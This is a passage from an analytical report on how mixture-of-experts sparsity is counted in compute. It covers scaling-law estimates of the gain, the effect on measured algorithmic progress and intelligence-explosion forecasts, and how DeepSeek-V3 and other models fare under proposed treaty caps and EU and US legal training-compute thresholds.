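Neither model was compute-optimal, however. According to the researchers' own formulas, a dense model with this compute budget should have about 31 billion parameters and train on about 200 billion tokens. An MoE model with Ling-mini-beta's budget should have about 6 billion active parameters and train on about 140 billion tokens. The MoE formula comes from a less sparse design, so Ling-mini-beta's optimal token count is probably somewhat higher. Both models therefore trained on roughly five to seven times the optimal number of tokens.

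This probably favours the MoE model, since the dense model's loss fell faster early in training. With 200 billion tokens, the dense model might have kept a clear lead. The loss curves don't prove this, because the researchers lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss, and they would have lowered it earlier in a shorter run. The sevenfold gain is therefore good evidence about heavily overtrained models, but weaker evidence about the compute-optimal multiplier.

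Developers often overtrain, as Microsoft AI did with its model, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For a developer who would otherwise have overtrained a dense model, the comparison with Ling-mini-beta may be more informative than a compute-optimal one.

The test also provides little evidence about growth with compute, since it covers one scale. Tian and colleagues compared the result with their prediction for 1e22 FLOP, which is close to the dense model's forward-pass compute. Ling-mini-beta used about 1.7e21. If the $C$ in their law refers to the MoE model's budget, the prediction is about 6 instead of 7, a difference too small to test with a single pair of models.

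### Gains in loss and gains on tasks

Abnar and colleagues tested whether an improvement in loss carries over to task performance by comparing models with the same loss but different sparsity. Sparse and dense models did about equally well on language understanding and world knowledge, but the sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. The researchers suggest that reading comprehension depends more on the amount of computation per token, which is lower in a sparse model. They warn that the result might not hold at larger scales, since larger compute budgets raise the best number of active parameters.

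A 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues found that adding experts helped models memorise, but that their reasoning ability levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameters. This would fit the idea that inactive parameters mainly store knowledge. However, a dense model with the same total parameters uses many more operations per token.

Ling-mini-beta's benchmark results are mixed. It averaged 45.5, against 44.0 for the dense model, and scored 51.8 against 35.4 on a test of whether code handles unusual inputs. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored only 35.7 against 48.0. But it did better on a competition mathematics benchmark, 29.8 against 23.7, so the results don't show a general weakness in reasoning.

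Artetxe and colleagues found that, without any examples in the prompt, their largest MoE model was slightly more accurate than a dense model that took about 50% more compute to train, averaging 75.0% against 74.2% over six tasks. The differences were larger after they trained the models further on a specific task, and some MoE models got worse. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, a 207-billion-parameter MoE model fell from 70.5% to 42.2%, while a 2.7-billion-parameter dense model rose from 65.9% to 90.0%. They used the same procedure for both kinds of model and suggest that a method designed for MoE models might work better.

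Sparse models may gain more than dense ones from extra computation when they answer questions. Abnar and colleagues had several models from the Qwen1.5 family answer school mathematics problems with reasoning of different lengths. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, and it rose faster for the only MoE model they tested than they would have expected from dense models with the same number of active parameters. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer could use some of the compute saved in training to generate longer answers and make up for a weakness in reasoning.

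### Extrapolating to frontier runs

A frontier training run of 1e26 FLOP uses about 100,000 times the largest compute budget in the sweeps by Abnar and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues, about 20,000 times the compute of Ling-mini-beta, and about 4,500 times that of the largest MoE model from 2021. The three fitted laws all predict that the gain grows with compute, but their predictions at 1e25 FLOP differ widely.

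| Fitted law | Active experts | Gain at 1e20 FLOP | Gain at 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 1 in 64 | 20 | more than 40 |
| Abnar and colleagues | 1 in 8 | 3 | about 150 |
| Abnar and colleagues | 1 in 32 | 6 | more than 10,000 |
| Tian and colleagues | 1 in 8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Tian and colleagues | 1 in 32 | 4 | 13 |

*Compute multipliers over dense models. The first row gives the paper's own figures. The others follow from the published coefficients, with one full-size expert active for Abnar and colleagues and a granularity of 12 for Tian and colleagues.*

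A 10,000-fold gain is not credible. It comes from the loss floor in the scaling law by Abnar and colleagues. The term $c(1-S)^{0.17}$ doesn't shrink as models grow, so it is effectively part of the floor, which is 1.40 for a dense model but 1.20 for a model with one in 32 experts active. As the MoE model's loss approaches 1.40, the compute a dense model needs to match it grows without limit.

Gundlach and colleagues describe the floor as a property of the text that should be the same for every model. Krajewski and colleagues make the same assumption, which rules out this kind of runaway growth. But their fitted floor is only 0.47, while the studies that Gundlach and colleagues review found floors between about 1.7 and 2.0. Over a narrow range of compute, a low floor with a slow decline can fit the data as well as a high floor with a faster decline, but the two predict different losses at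 larger scales. Tian and colleagues assume a power law for loss with no floor. The fits are accurate within the range of the experiments, but they provide little evidence about losses at 1e25 FLOP.

There are also reasons to expect the growth to slow. Zoubeirou a Mayaki's theory gives MoE and dense models the same scaling exponent, which would make the multiplier roughly constant at a fixed sparsity. Microsoft AI's researchers found that the benefits of many architecture changes shrink as compute grows. Scaling laws that cover more design choices, such as the one in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), can't replace measurements at larger scales.

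A larger version of the existing sweeps would settle the size of the gain. A laboratory would train dense and MoE models on the same text at budgets from 1e20 to 1e23 FLOP, tuning the number of tokens and the learning rate separately for each design at each budget. It would fit both sets of results with a common floor and repeat some runs to measure random variation. A second set of runs, with overtrained models, would show whether the gain differs for developers who want a small model.

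The predictions differ enough to test. For a design with one in 32 experts active, the law by Tian and colleagues predicts that the gain doubles from about 4 at 1e20 FLOP to about 8 at 1e23, while a constant gain would stay at 4. At 1e23 FLOP, the difference between gains of 4 and 8 is about 0.026 in loss on the Chinchilla curve, so a laboratory would need precise measurements. It would also need to train a dense model with up to about 8e23 FLOP to match the MoE model. That is roughly the compute of the largest models on Microsoft AI's ladder, so a large company could afford the experiment.

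## What each convention does to measured progress and forecasts

Until a laboratory publishes an experiment like that, forecasters have to work with a range of gains from sparsity. Three values cover most of the range: 2, which Gundlach and colleagues assumed; 3, the multiplier of the example model; and 7, which Tian and colleagues predicted for 1e22 FLOP. Effective compute is the same whichever of its two factors an analyst assigns the gain to, but the choice changes the factors' growth rates. That change can be small or very large, depending on how much other progress happened in the same period.

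### Sparsity's share of algorithmic progress

Compute multipliers multiply, so it makes sense to divide a total gain $G$ on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of $g$ accounts for a share of $\ln g / \ln G$. In the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for the decade to 2023, a factor of 2 accounts for 7%, a factor of 3 for 11%, and a factor of 7 for 19%. Counting the factor of 7 as compute instead of algorithmic progress would reduce the algorithmic gain to about 3,100-fold and lengthen the halving time from eight months to about ten.

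Even these shares are probably too high for that period, because they assume the whole field had switched to MoE by 2023. Many of the models in the dataset were not Transformers.

MoE's share is much larger in a narrower account of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the correction of its training settings, produced less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. Byrnes credits MoE with a factor of 2, or perhaps 3 with the refinements in DeepSeek-V3, which is 30% to 48% of a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale. He says he has never trained a language model, and he takes most of his figures from Gundlach and colleagues, so his estimate is not independent evidence. If it is right, how sparsity is classified matters a great deal, though someone who starts from a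 22,000-fold gain could ignore the question.

### Moving the gain between two growth rates

The classification matters most for recent years, because developers adopted MoE over a short period. Suppose they switched from dense to MoE models over three years in which algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year and executed operations grew 5x a year. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew 27-fold. If sparsity accounted for a factor of 7, everything else accounted for $27/7 \approx 3.9$, or about 1.6x a year. Compute grew 125-fold in executed operations, but 875-fold, or about 9.6x a year, in loss-matched operations.

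| How the analyst counts compute | Compute growth a year | Algorithmic growth a year | Effective compute growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed operations | 5x | 3x | 15x |
| Loss-matched, sparse gain of 3 | 7.2x | 2.1x | 15x |
| Loss-matched, sparse gain of 7 | 9.6x | 1.6x | 15x |
| All parameters, sparsity ratio of 28 | 15.2x | 0.99x | 15x |

With a gain of 7, the choice of convention changes the halving time for algorithms from about 8 months to about 18. The last row uses the sparsity ratio of Microsoft AI's model. An analyst who counted all parameters would conclude that algorithms had got slightly worse over the three years, although developers had found many improvements.

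The effect is smaller over longer periods. Taking the same factor of 7 out of six years of progress at 3x a year leaves 2.2x a year, and taking it out of ten years leaves 2.5x. The effect is also smaller if total progress was faster. At 10x a year, a sevenfold gain is 28% of three years' progress on a logarithmic scale, compared with 59% at 3x.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Forecasters usually start from a published growth rate, and most published rates come from observing models that companies have released. Benchmarks make this difficult because models often outgrow them within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the problem by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its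 capability overtakes the difficulty. They then relate a model's capability $C_m$ to its training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

The slope $k$ measures how much capability a developer gets from more compute, and $b$ rises when algorithms or data improve. The researchers estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ a year.

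The range around that figure is 1x to 50x a year, mostly because $k$ is uncertain. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4x, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the other two.

This method can't separate the effect of sparsity from other improvements. All three Llama generations are dense, so $k$ describes dense models. If an MoE model gets more capability from the same compute, the gain is counted in $b$, along with gains from better data and better post-training (the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text). The formula also assumes that $k$ is the same for every model. If sparsity helps more at larger scales, the growing benefit is also counted in $b$, where it looks like continuing algorithmic innovation. The researchers acknowledge that they don't have enough data to test for this. A separate term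 for MoE models would require data on which models are sparse and how many operations each one took, and developers of the leading closed models often publish neither.

The convention would still noticeably change the result. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and algorithms account for 0.30 of that, or a little over half. A sevenfold gain from sparsity adds $0.168 \times \ln 7 \approx 0.33$ units, or 0.11 a year over three years. Counting it as compute would reduce the algorithms' share to about a third and their growth rate from 6x a year to 3x.

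Other recent estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. For 2023 to 2025, it estimates a rate of 16x to 60x a year, including post-training. This rate describes how quickly developers can match what others have already done, which may be faster than progress at the frontier. Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter on software progress gives a best guess of about 10x a year, also including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The author expects his guess would change from day to day.

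He also doubts that new architectures could explain such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year implies a millionfold difference in efficiency between two models that look fairly similar. MoE is one of the few obvious differences between them. A 7x gain, the largest plausible estimate for sparsity, would explain only about 14% of a millionfold difference on a logarithmic scale.

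### Estimates from experiments, and the role of data

Experiments that control more of the differences between models find much slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives growth of about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reports about 1.6x a year from a public competition to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Every entry uses the same data and at most 124 million active parameters. A sparse entry could store many more, so the competition in effect measures executed operations. Gundlach used AI systems to estimate the operations in each winning entry and found that nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Better software and faster use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

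Better training text could explain much of the gap between 1.6x and 10x. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge objects to using "algorithmic progress" for all the progress that compute doesn't explain, because much of it comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two at budgets of 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and six years of better recipes a factor of 3.7.

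Multiplying these two figures gives a 44-fold gain, but when Patel and Han changed both together, the gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same shortfall when they combined several improvements to the Transformer.

The comparison leaves out sparsity. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, both dense, and Patel and Han don't list MoE layers among the main changes between them. A threefold gain from sparsity on top of the 3.7 would bring the recipes' contribution to about 11, nearly equal to that of data, and a sevenfold gain would bring it to about 26. Some of that gain would probably disappear in combination with the other changes. Even so, the finding that data contributed over three times as much as models holds only if sparsity, one of the largest model changes of the period, is left out.

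Patel and Han argue that many innovations, including MoE, contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, since memory, bandwidth and training stability all cause trouble as models grow. This is close to the view that sparsity belongs with compute. The argument fits stability methods and better software well, but it fits MoE less well, because an MoE model saves arithmetic and needs more memory, which worsens one of those constraints. Abnar et al. and Tian et al. also found a gain at equal operations, at budgets that a dense model could have used without difficulty.

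Gundlach thinks that better text at a fixed quantity gave only about a 2- to 4-fold gain between 2019 and 2026, and that much of the apparent gain came from using text better, for example by not training on the same documents many times. Byrnes assigns a large role to data. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched GPT-2 for about $73, while the original cost about $43,000, a 600-fold saving in seven years. To explain the saving, Byrnes suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data, though he offers this only as a plausible story. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

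The estimates treat a gain from sparsity in three different ways:

| Estimate | Algorithmic growth a year | Where the gain from sparsity goes |
|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | Into the residual, with data and post-training |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | Into the residual, with data and post-training |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10x | Into the residual, with data and post-training |
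| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | A fixed factor of 2 taken from earlier papers |
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | Left out, since the recipes are dense |

A forecaster therefore needs a figure from another source to subtract the gains from sparsity from any of the first three rates, and has nothing to subtract from the last.

### A one-off switch and a steady rate

If developers had finished moving to MoE by the end of the three years in the example, a forecaster who extended the rate of 3x a year would predict another 27-fold gain over the next three. Without a second switch of the same kind, the other improvements would supply a gain of about 3.9-fold, so the forecast would be about seven times too high.

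Counting the gain as compute doesn't prevent this error. The compute series then grows 9.6x a year, and extending it gives a forecast of another 875-fold increase, although the number of operations that chips execute grows only 125-fold. The forecast of effective compute is again seven times too high, because it still extrapolates a gain that can happen only once.

The error is easier to notice on the compute side, however. Forecasters can compare growth in compute with chip production and companies' spending plans, and 9.6x a year would soon look wrong. They have no similar check on an algorithmic residual. The safest approach is to keep executed operations as the compute series and project sparsity separately, with an estimate of how much gain is left.

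Byrnes describes the same mistake with the Transformer. If its advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because models get larger, the usual method counts that growth as algorithmic progress. He puts the resulting gain at 50% a year, but a tenfold gain over seven years is about 39% a year.

Byrnes also suspects that some estimates count the same progress twice. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. The company could record the recovery as a compute multiplier of 1.5, but an outsider who assumes a constant 60% utilisation has already counted it in the growth of compute. Byrnes thinks such double counting may help explain Amodei's estimate of about 4x a year, which he finds too high. He is guessing about figures that Anthropic hasn't published, and some of the multipliers could come from data.

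### Whether rising sparsity can continue the gain

Developers switch from dense to MoE models only once, but they can keep adding experts. If each generation activated a smaller share of its parameters than the last, sparsity could keep raising efficiency at a roughly steady rate for some time.

At 1e22 FLOP, Tian and colleagues' law predicts a gain of 7x with one in 32 experts active, about 9x with one in 64 and about 11x with one in 128. The formula adds a small constant to the active share, which limits the gain to about 14x at that budget, however many experts the developer adds. A developer already at one in 32 could therefore gain at most another factor of 2, or less than eight months of progress at 3x a year. The law comes from much smaller experiments and could be wrong about the limit, but Microsoft AI's measured gains from extra experts were smaller than it predicts.

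Under the same law, compute growth of 5x a year raises the gain from sparsity by about 17% a year, even if sparsity stays the same and there are no new ideas. This increase would stop if compute stopped growing, so a forecaster who includes it in an algorithmic trend will overestimate progress when chips are scarce.

Developers may also run short of text. On the simple model from the comparison of dense and MoE models, a sparse model with a gain of $k$ needs $k$ times as many tokens per active parameter. With the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter for dense models, a compute-optimal run of $C$ operations then uses

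$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,k\,C}{6}}$$

tokens. At 1e26 FLOP, a dense model needs about 18 trillion tokens and an MoE model with a gain of 7 about 48 trillion. Microsoft AI's main training run used 30 trillion.

In slides on synthetic training data, Tramel (2026) takes the more pessimistic view that an MoE model's data needs grow with its total parameters. By that rule, a sparsity ratio of 28 would raise the requirement at 1e26 FLOP to nearly 100 trillion tokens. Tramel adds that, in practitioners' experience, training on the same text more than about twice harms MoE models more than dense ones. Unless synthetic text fills the gap, sparsity makes developers exhaust the available text with less compute.

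Total parameter counts are rising. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about language models, gives 2.4 trillion parameters for Qwen 3.8 Max and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Without active parameter counts, these figures don't show whether models are becoming sparser or just larger.

### Progress with compute held fixed

Some forecasts depend on the rate of algorithmic progress when compute doesn't grow. The best known are forecasts of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms, which make them better researchers. In this scenario, the feedback loop is fast enough to transform their abilities on the same chips.

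Forethought, a research organisation, used Gundlach and colleagues' results in an August 2026 analysis of the pace of algorithmic progress. With compute growing as it did historically, the reconstructed gain from 2017 to 2025 was about 21,400-fold. If every run had used 1e18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold. The compute needed halves about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, so progress at fixed compute after that change would be much slower.

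The 13-month figure depends heavily on the dates. Gundlach and colleagues spread the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58x a year and a halving time of about 18 months. The 21,400-fold figure comes from an earlier version of the calculation. The current version gives 3,360-fold by 2023, a halving time of about 11 months. The 20-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues gave for 1e18 FLOP in 2025 applies to 1e16 FLOP in their revised version. The Transformer's advantage grows about sixfold between those budgets, so a 20-fold gain at the smaller one is roughly consistent with a 155-fold gain at the larger.

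Forethought argues that the comparison understates the effect of compute, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the MoE gain as a constant factor of 2, while later studies found that it grows with compute. Under Tian and colleagues' law, which counts only the forward pass, the gain with one in 32 experts active is about 2.9 at 1e18 FLOP and 9 at 1e23, roughly the budget at the end of the reconstruction. The objection is reasonable, but using these gains instead of 2 only shortens the halving times from about 7 and 13 months to about 6 and 12.

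Whether slower fixed-compute progress makes a software-only explosion less likely depends on how well past progress predicts future progress. The argument that it does is that if algorithms improved half as fast as forecasters believed once growth in compute is removed, automated researchers would start from a lower rate. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) makes a related argument from the compute-dependent advances he studied with Sanderson and colleagues. Since these were the largest advances, he expects AI researchers without more chips to struggle to find and test the next ones. Tom Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though the world can support fewer frontier-scale runs. Josephson answers that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced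 chips.

Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. If different algorithms become useful at different scales, the algorithms available at 1e18 FLOP are weak evidence about what researchers could find at the scale where an explosion might begin. After a build-up to runs of 1e32 FLOP, automated researchers might have many options that don't exist at 1e27. Forethought concludes that scale-dependence can support either side. The second argument is more speculative because it relies on algorithms nobody has seen, whereas the first at least has a measured example.

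Whether sparsity counts as algorithmic progress affects estimates of the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when growth is steady, this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, a value above 1 leads to an explosion in the simplest models. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1, and many assume algorithmic progress of 3x a year. Counting a sevenfold sparse gain over three years as compute instead would cut that rate to 1.6x a year and the return to research to about 41% of its former value, so an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.5.

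For this question, though, the gain belongs with algorithms. The scenario fixes the number of chips, and a developer can adopt a sparser design without buying more, apart from the memory it needs. Counting the gain as compute would make the loss-matched compute figure grow while compute is supposed to stay constant. But developers can't switch to MoE a second time, so a forecaster should remove the gain from the rate they project forward.

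Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research would reach the tipping point, where the process sustains itself, if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, though they note that it has been increasing. In their formula, slower algorithmic growth raises the threshold in proportion. With everything else unchanged, removing the one-off sparse gain would raise the threshold from 15% to about 21% if algorithmic growth including that gain was 10x a year, or to about 37% if it was 3x.

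### A treaty cap of 1e24 FLOP

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Forethought discusses, recommends a maximum of 1e24 FLOP. It assumes that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and uses this to justify restricting algorithmic research as well.

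Suppose that the treaty counts executed operations, as most existing rules seem to. A developer who trains an MoE model with exactly 1e24 FLOP gets the loss of a dense model trained with 3e24 to 7e24. At 3x a year, the number of years of progress that this is worth is

$$t = \frac{\ln g}{\ln 3}$$

which is 1 year for a gain of 3 and about 1.8 years for a gain of 7. If the treaty counted loss-matched compute instead, the same developer could execute only about 1.4e23 to 3.3e23 operations.

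This headroom exists only if the people who chose the limit based it on dense models. If they looked at what recent MoE models could do with 1e24 FLOP, they have already allowed for most of it, and only further increases in sparsity would weaken the limit. The treaty's drafters would therefore need to define how to count and know which kind of model their evidence came from.

The sparse gain equals more years of progress if algorithms improve more slowly under a cap. Every permitted run would use 1e24 FLOP or less, so progress that depends on growing compute would mostly stop. With Forethought's 13-month halving time, threefold and sevenfold gains equal about 1.7 and 3 years of progress. That halving time applies at 1e18 FLOP and could differ at 1e24, but the direction of the effect is clear. Forethought concludes that a cap would last longer than the treaty's drafters assumed and that the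 case for restricting research is weaker. That seems right for improvements that depend on scale, but Epoch AI suggests in its newsletter that better data may be behind much recent progress, and it's unclear how much of that depends on larger runs.

Slowing algorithmic progress while allowing compute to grow would be harder. *AI 2040*, another proposal that Forethought discusses, would do this by letting the largest runs grow from 1e26 FLOP to 1e32 by 2035. As runs get larger, scale-dependent methods become more valuable and easier to recognise, since even a poor implementation of a much better method would outperform a well-tuned older one. MoE already exists, so nobody would have to discover it. If Tian and colleagues' law held over that range, which is far beyond any evidence for it, the gain from a design with one in 32 experts active would grow almost fourfold as compute rose by a factor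 of a million. An estimate based on executed operations would count that growth as algorithmic progress, so the proposal would appear to have failed to slow algorithms even if researchers had found nothing new.

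## What each convention does to legal compute thresholds

Treaty caps are still proposals, but governments already impose extra legal duties on AI developers whose models exceed a set number of training operations. The counting rule matters as much as the threshold, because some MoE models have 18 or 28 times as many total parameters as active ones. This section starts with the European Union, which has published detailed counting rules.

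### What the EU's AI Act counts

The AI Act regulates companies that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) in the EU. If a model poses "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of the Act that month but did not change this threshold.

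The count is cumulative. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists pre-training (the main training run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that belong in it. Neither Recital 111 nor Article 51 mentions sparsity. But Article 51 refers to the computation "used" for a model's training, which best fits the operations actually executed, not the 3e25 FLOP that a dense model would have needed to match the example model.

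The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets them. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also introduce a second number, 1e23 FLOP. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more compute than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission had proposed 1e22 and raised the figure after a public consultation.

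For the 1e23 threshold, developers count the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For 1e25, they also count other work that improves the model, such as generating private synthetic data, including any samples they throw away. They can leave out compute spent only on learning how to train more efficiently. A company's experiments with router designs therefore don't count towards either threshold, and neither do the operations that the router later saves.

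### Sparse models in the Commission's annex

An annex to the guidelines gives two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method is the chip-time calculation Epoch AI uses. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of full training passes by the operations in each. For "some dense" Transformer language models, the annex simplifies this to the usual rule, $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the total number of parameters. Developers may use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and they count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

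The annex doesn't mention MoE models, but the better reading is clearly that the architecture-based method should use their active parameters. The annex's formula is explicitly for dense models, and the general method above it counts the operations performed. The hardware-based method also excludes operations that chips never execute. The Commission offers the two methods as estimates of the same quantity, and for an MoE model they can agree only if the architecture-based one uses active parameters. A developer could still easily enter an MoE model's total parameter count, since $P$ stands for total parameters and the guidelines elsewhere describe training compute as typically proportional to parameters times training examples.

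Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) studied cumulative compute for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They recommend counting only the activated experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. They would also leave out operations that chips skip because individual parameters are set to zero. The editors stress that these are the researchers' opinions, not the Commission's position.

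Mistakenly counting all of a small model's parameters when estimating its training compute could decide whether the Act covers it. Ling-mini-beta's training compute is a twentieth of the 1e23 FLOP criterion if only active parameters are counted, but just above it if all are. Recital 98, from which the Commission derives the criterion, has the same ambiguity. It describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose, and Ling-mini-beta has that many only if its inactive parameters count. The criterion is only indicative, however, and a model below it is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

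A developer can also build an MoE model from models it has already trained, using each as an expert. Suppose it combines ten models that took 5e24 FLOP each. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest, 5e24, because they expect the combination to draw on existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train all the weights that a developer combines, which seems to mean 5e25. The combined model would therefore be below the 1e25 threshold under the first rule and at five times the threshold under the second. The Commission's rule is easier to defend here, since all of that compute contributed to parameters in the final model.

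### DeepSeek-V3 under a threshold of 1e25

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test because its developer published the figures needed for each count. With its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule gives

$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Counting only the active parameters gives about a third of the EU threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters gives 6.0e25 FLOP, six times the threshold. The table also gives loss-matched figures, which use gains of 3 and 7 from much smaller experiments, and the same calculations for Microsoft AI's model.

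| How the regulator counts | DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Executed operations | 3.3e24 | 6.2e24 |
| Loss-matched, gain of 3 | 9.9e24 | 1.9e25 |
| Loss-matched, gain of 7 | 2.3e25 | 4.4e25 |
| All parameters | 6.0e25 | 1.7e26 |

*Training compute in FLOP, for the main training run only.*

Microsoft's model and DeepSeek-V3 are both below 1e25 if the regulator counts only executed operations, and above it if the regulator counts all parameters. In loss-matched compute, Microsoft's model is above 1e25 at either gain. DeepSeek-V3 is about 1% below it with a gain of 3 and would be above it with a gain of 3.05. Nobody has measured the gain for either model.

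The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main run as part of the same model, so the further training that produced DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek-V3 would probably count toward these totals. If only executed operations are counted, DeepSeek would have needed another 6.7e24 FLOP, twice the compute of the main run, to reach the threshold.

Chip-hours provide a rough check. At the peak speed the annex uses for Nvidia's H100, 989 trillion operations per second, DeepSeek's 2.78 million chip-hours allow at most 9.9e24 FLOP. A total of 3.3e24 implies that the chips ran at about a third of peak speed, within the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues consider normal. A total of 6.0e25 would require six times the peak speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which roughly doubles the peak, but even then the chips could have performed only a third of the required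 operations.

Applied to the same data, the hardware-based method gives an estimate of 9.9e24 FLOP with the 8-bit peak and the 50% utilisation that the annex assumes in its examples. This is three times the count from active parameters and almost exactly at the threshold. MoE models often run at a lower share of peak speed than dense ones, so a regulator who assumes a typical utilisation will tend to overstate their compute. The method works for sparse models only if the developer reports measured utilisation.

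### Thresholds in the United States

American rules have used a higher threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on any model trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI after training, lists the order as revoked. In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which used the same compute threshold and a minimum training cost of $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

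California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which also uses 1e26, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law has a separate rule for sparse models, and both refer to computing power used in training, which suggests that their thresholds count executed operations.

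DeepSeek-V3 is below the American threshold of 1e26 FLOP under every counting convention, and Microsoft's model is above it only if the regulator counts inactive parameters. But a higher threshold only moves the disagreement to larger runs. If sparsity gives a sevenfold efficiency gain, any MoE run that executes between 1.4e25 and 1e26 FLOP is below the threshold but produces a model that matches a dense one trained with more than 1e26 FLOP.

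### Counting executed operations and accepting the gap

Lawmakers can keep counting executed operations and accept that some sparse models will be exempt while equally good dense models are not. Executed operations are the easiest to verify because a developer can estimate them separately from active parameters and from chip-hours. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates and investigate large differences. Cloud companies could also confirm how much hardware a customer used, although this might need new laws or voluntary cooperation.

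They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since the developer may have under-reported it. This check would work badly for sparse models. If the regulator's comparison curve comes mostly from dense models, an MoE developer that reports its compute accurately will look suspicious. DeepSeek-V3, for example, would perform like a model trained with about 1e25 to 2.3e25 FLOP, though its reported compute is 3.3e24. The regulator would need a separate curve for MoE models, or at least to ask about the architecture before opening an investigation.

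The rule rewards developers for choosing sparse designs, but the compute they save already gives them a stronger reason to do so. Erben and colleagues point out that companies have tended to use such savings to train better models instead of cutting their compute. A company that does this will often end up above the threshold anyway. The gap mainly helps developers whose compute budgets are just below the threshold. An MoE run of 9e24 FLOP would be exempt in the EU, yet the resulting model could match a dense model trained with 2.7e25 to 6.3e25 FLOP.

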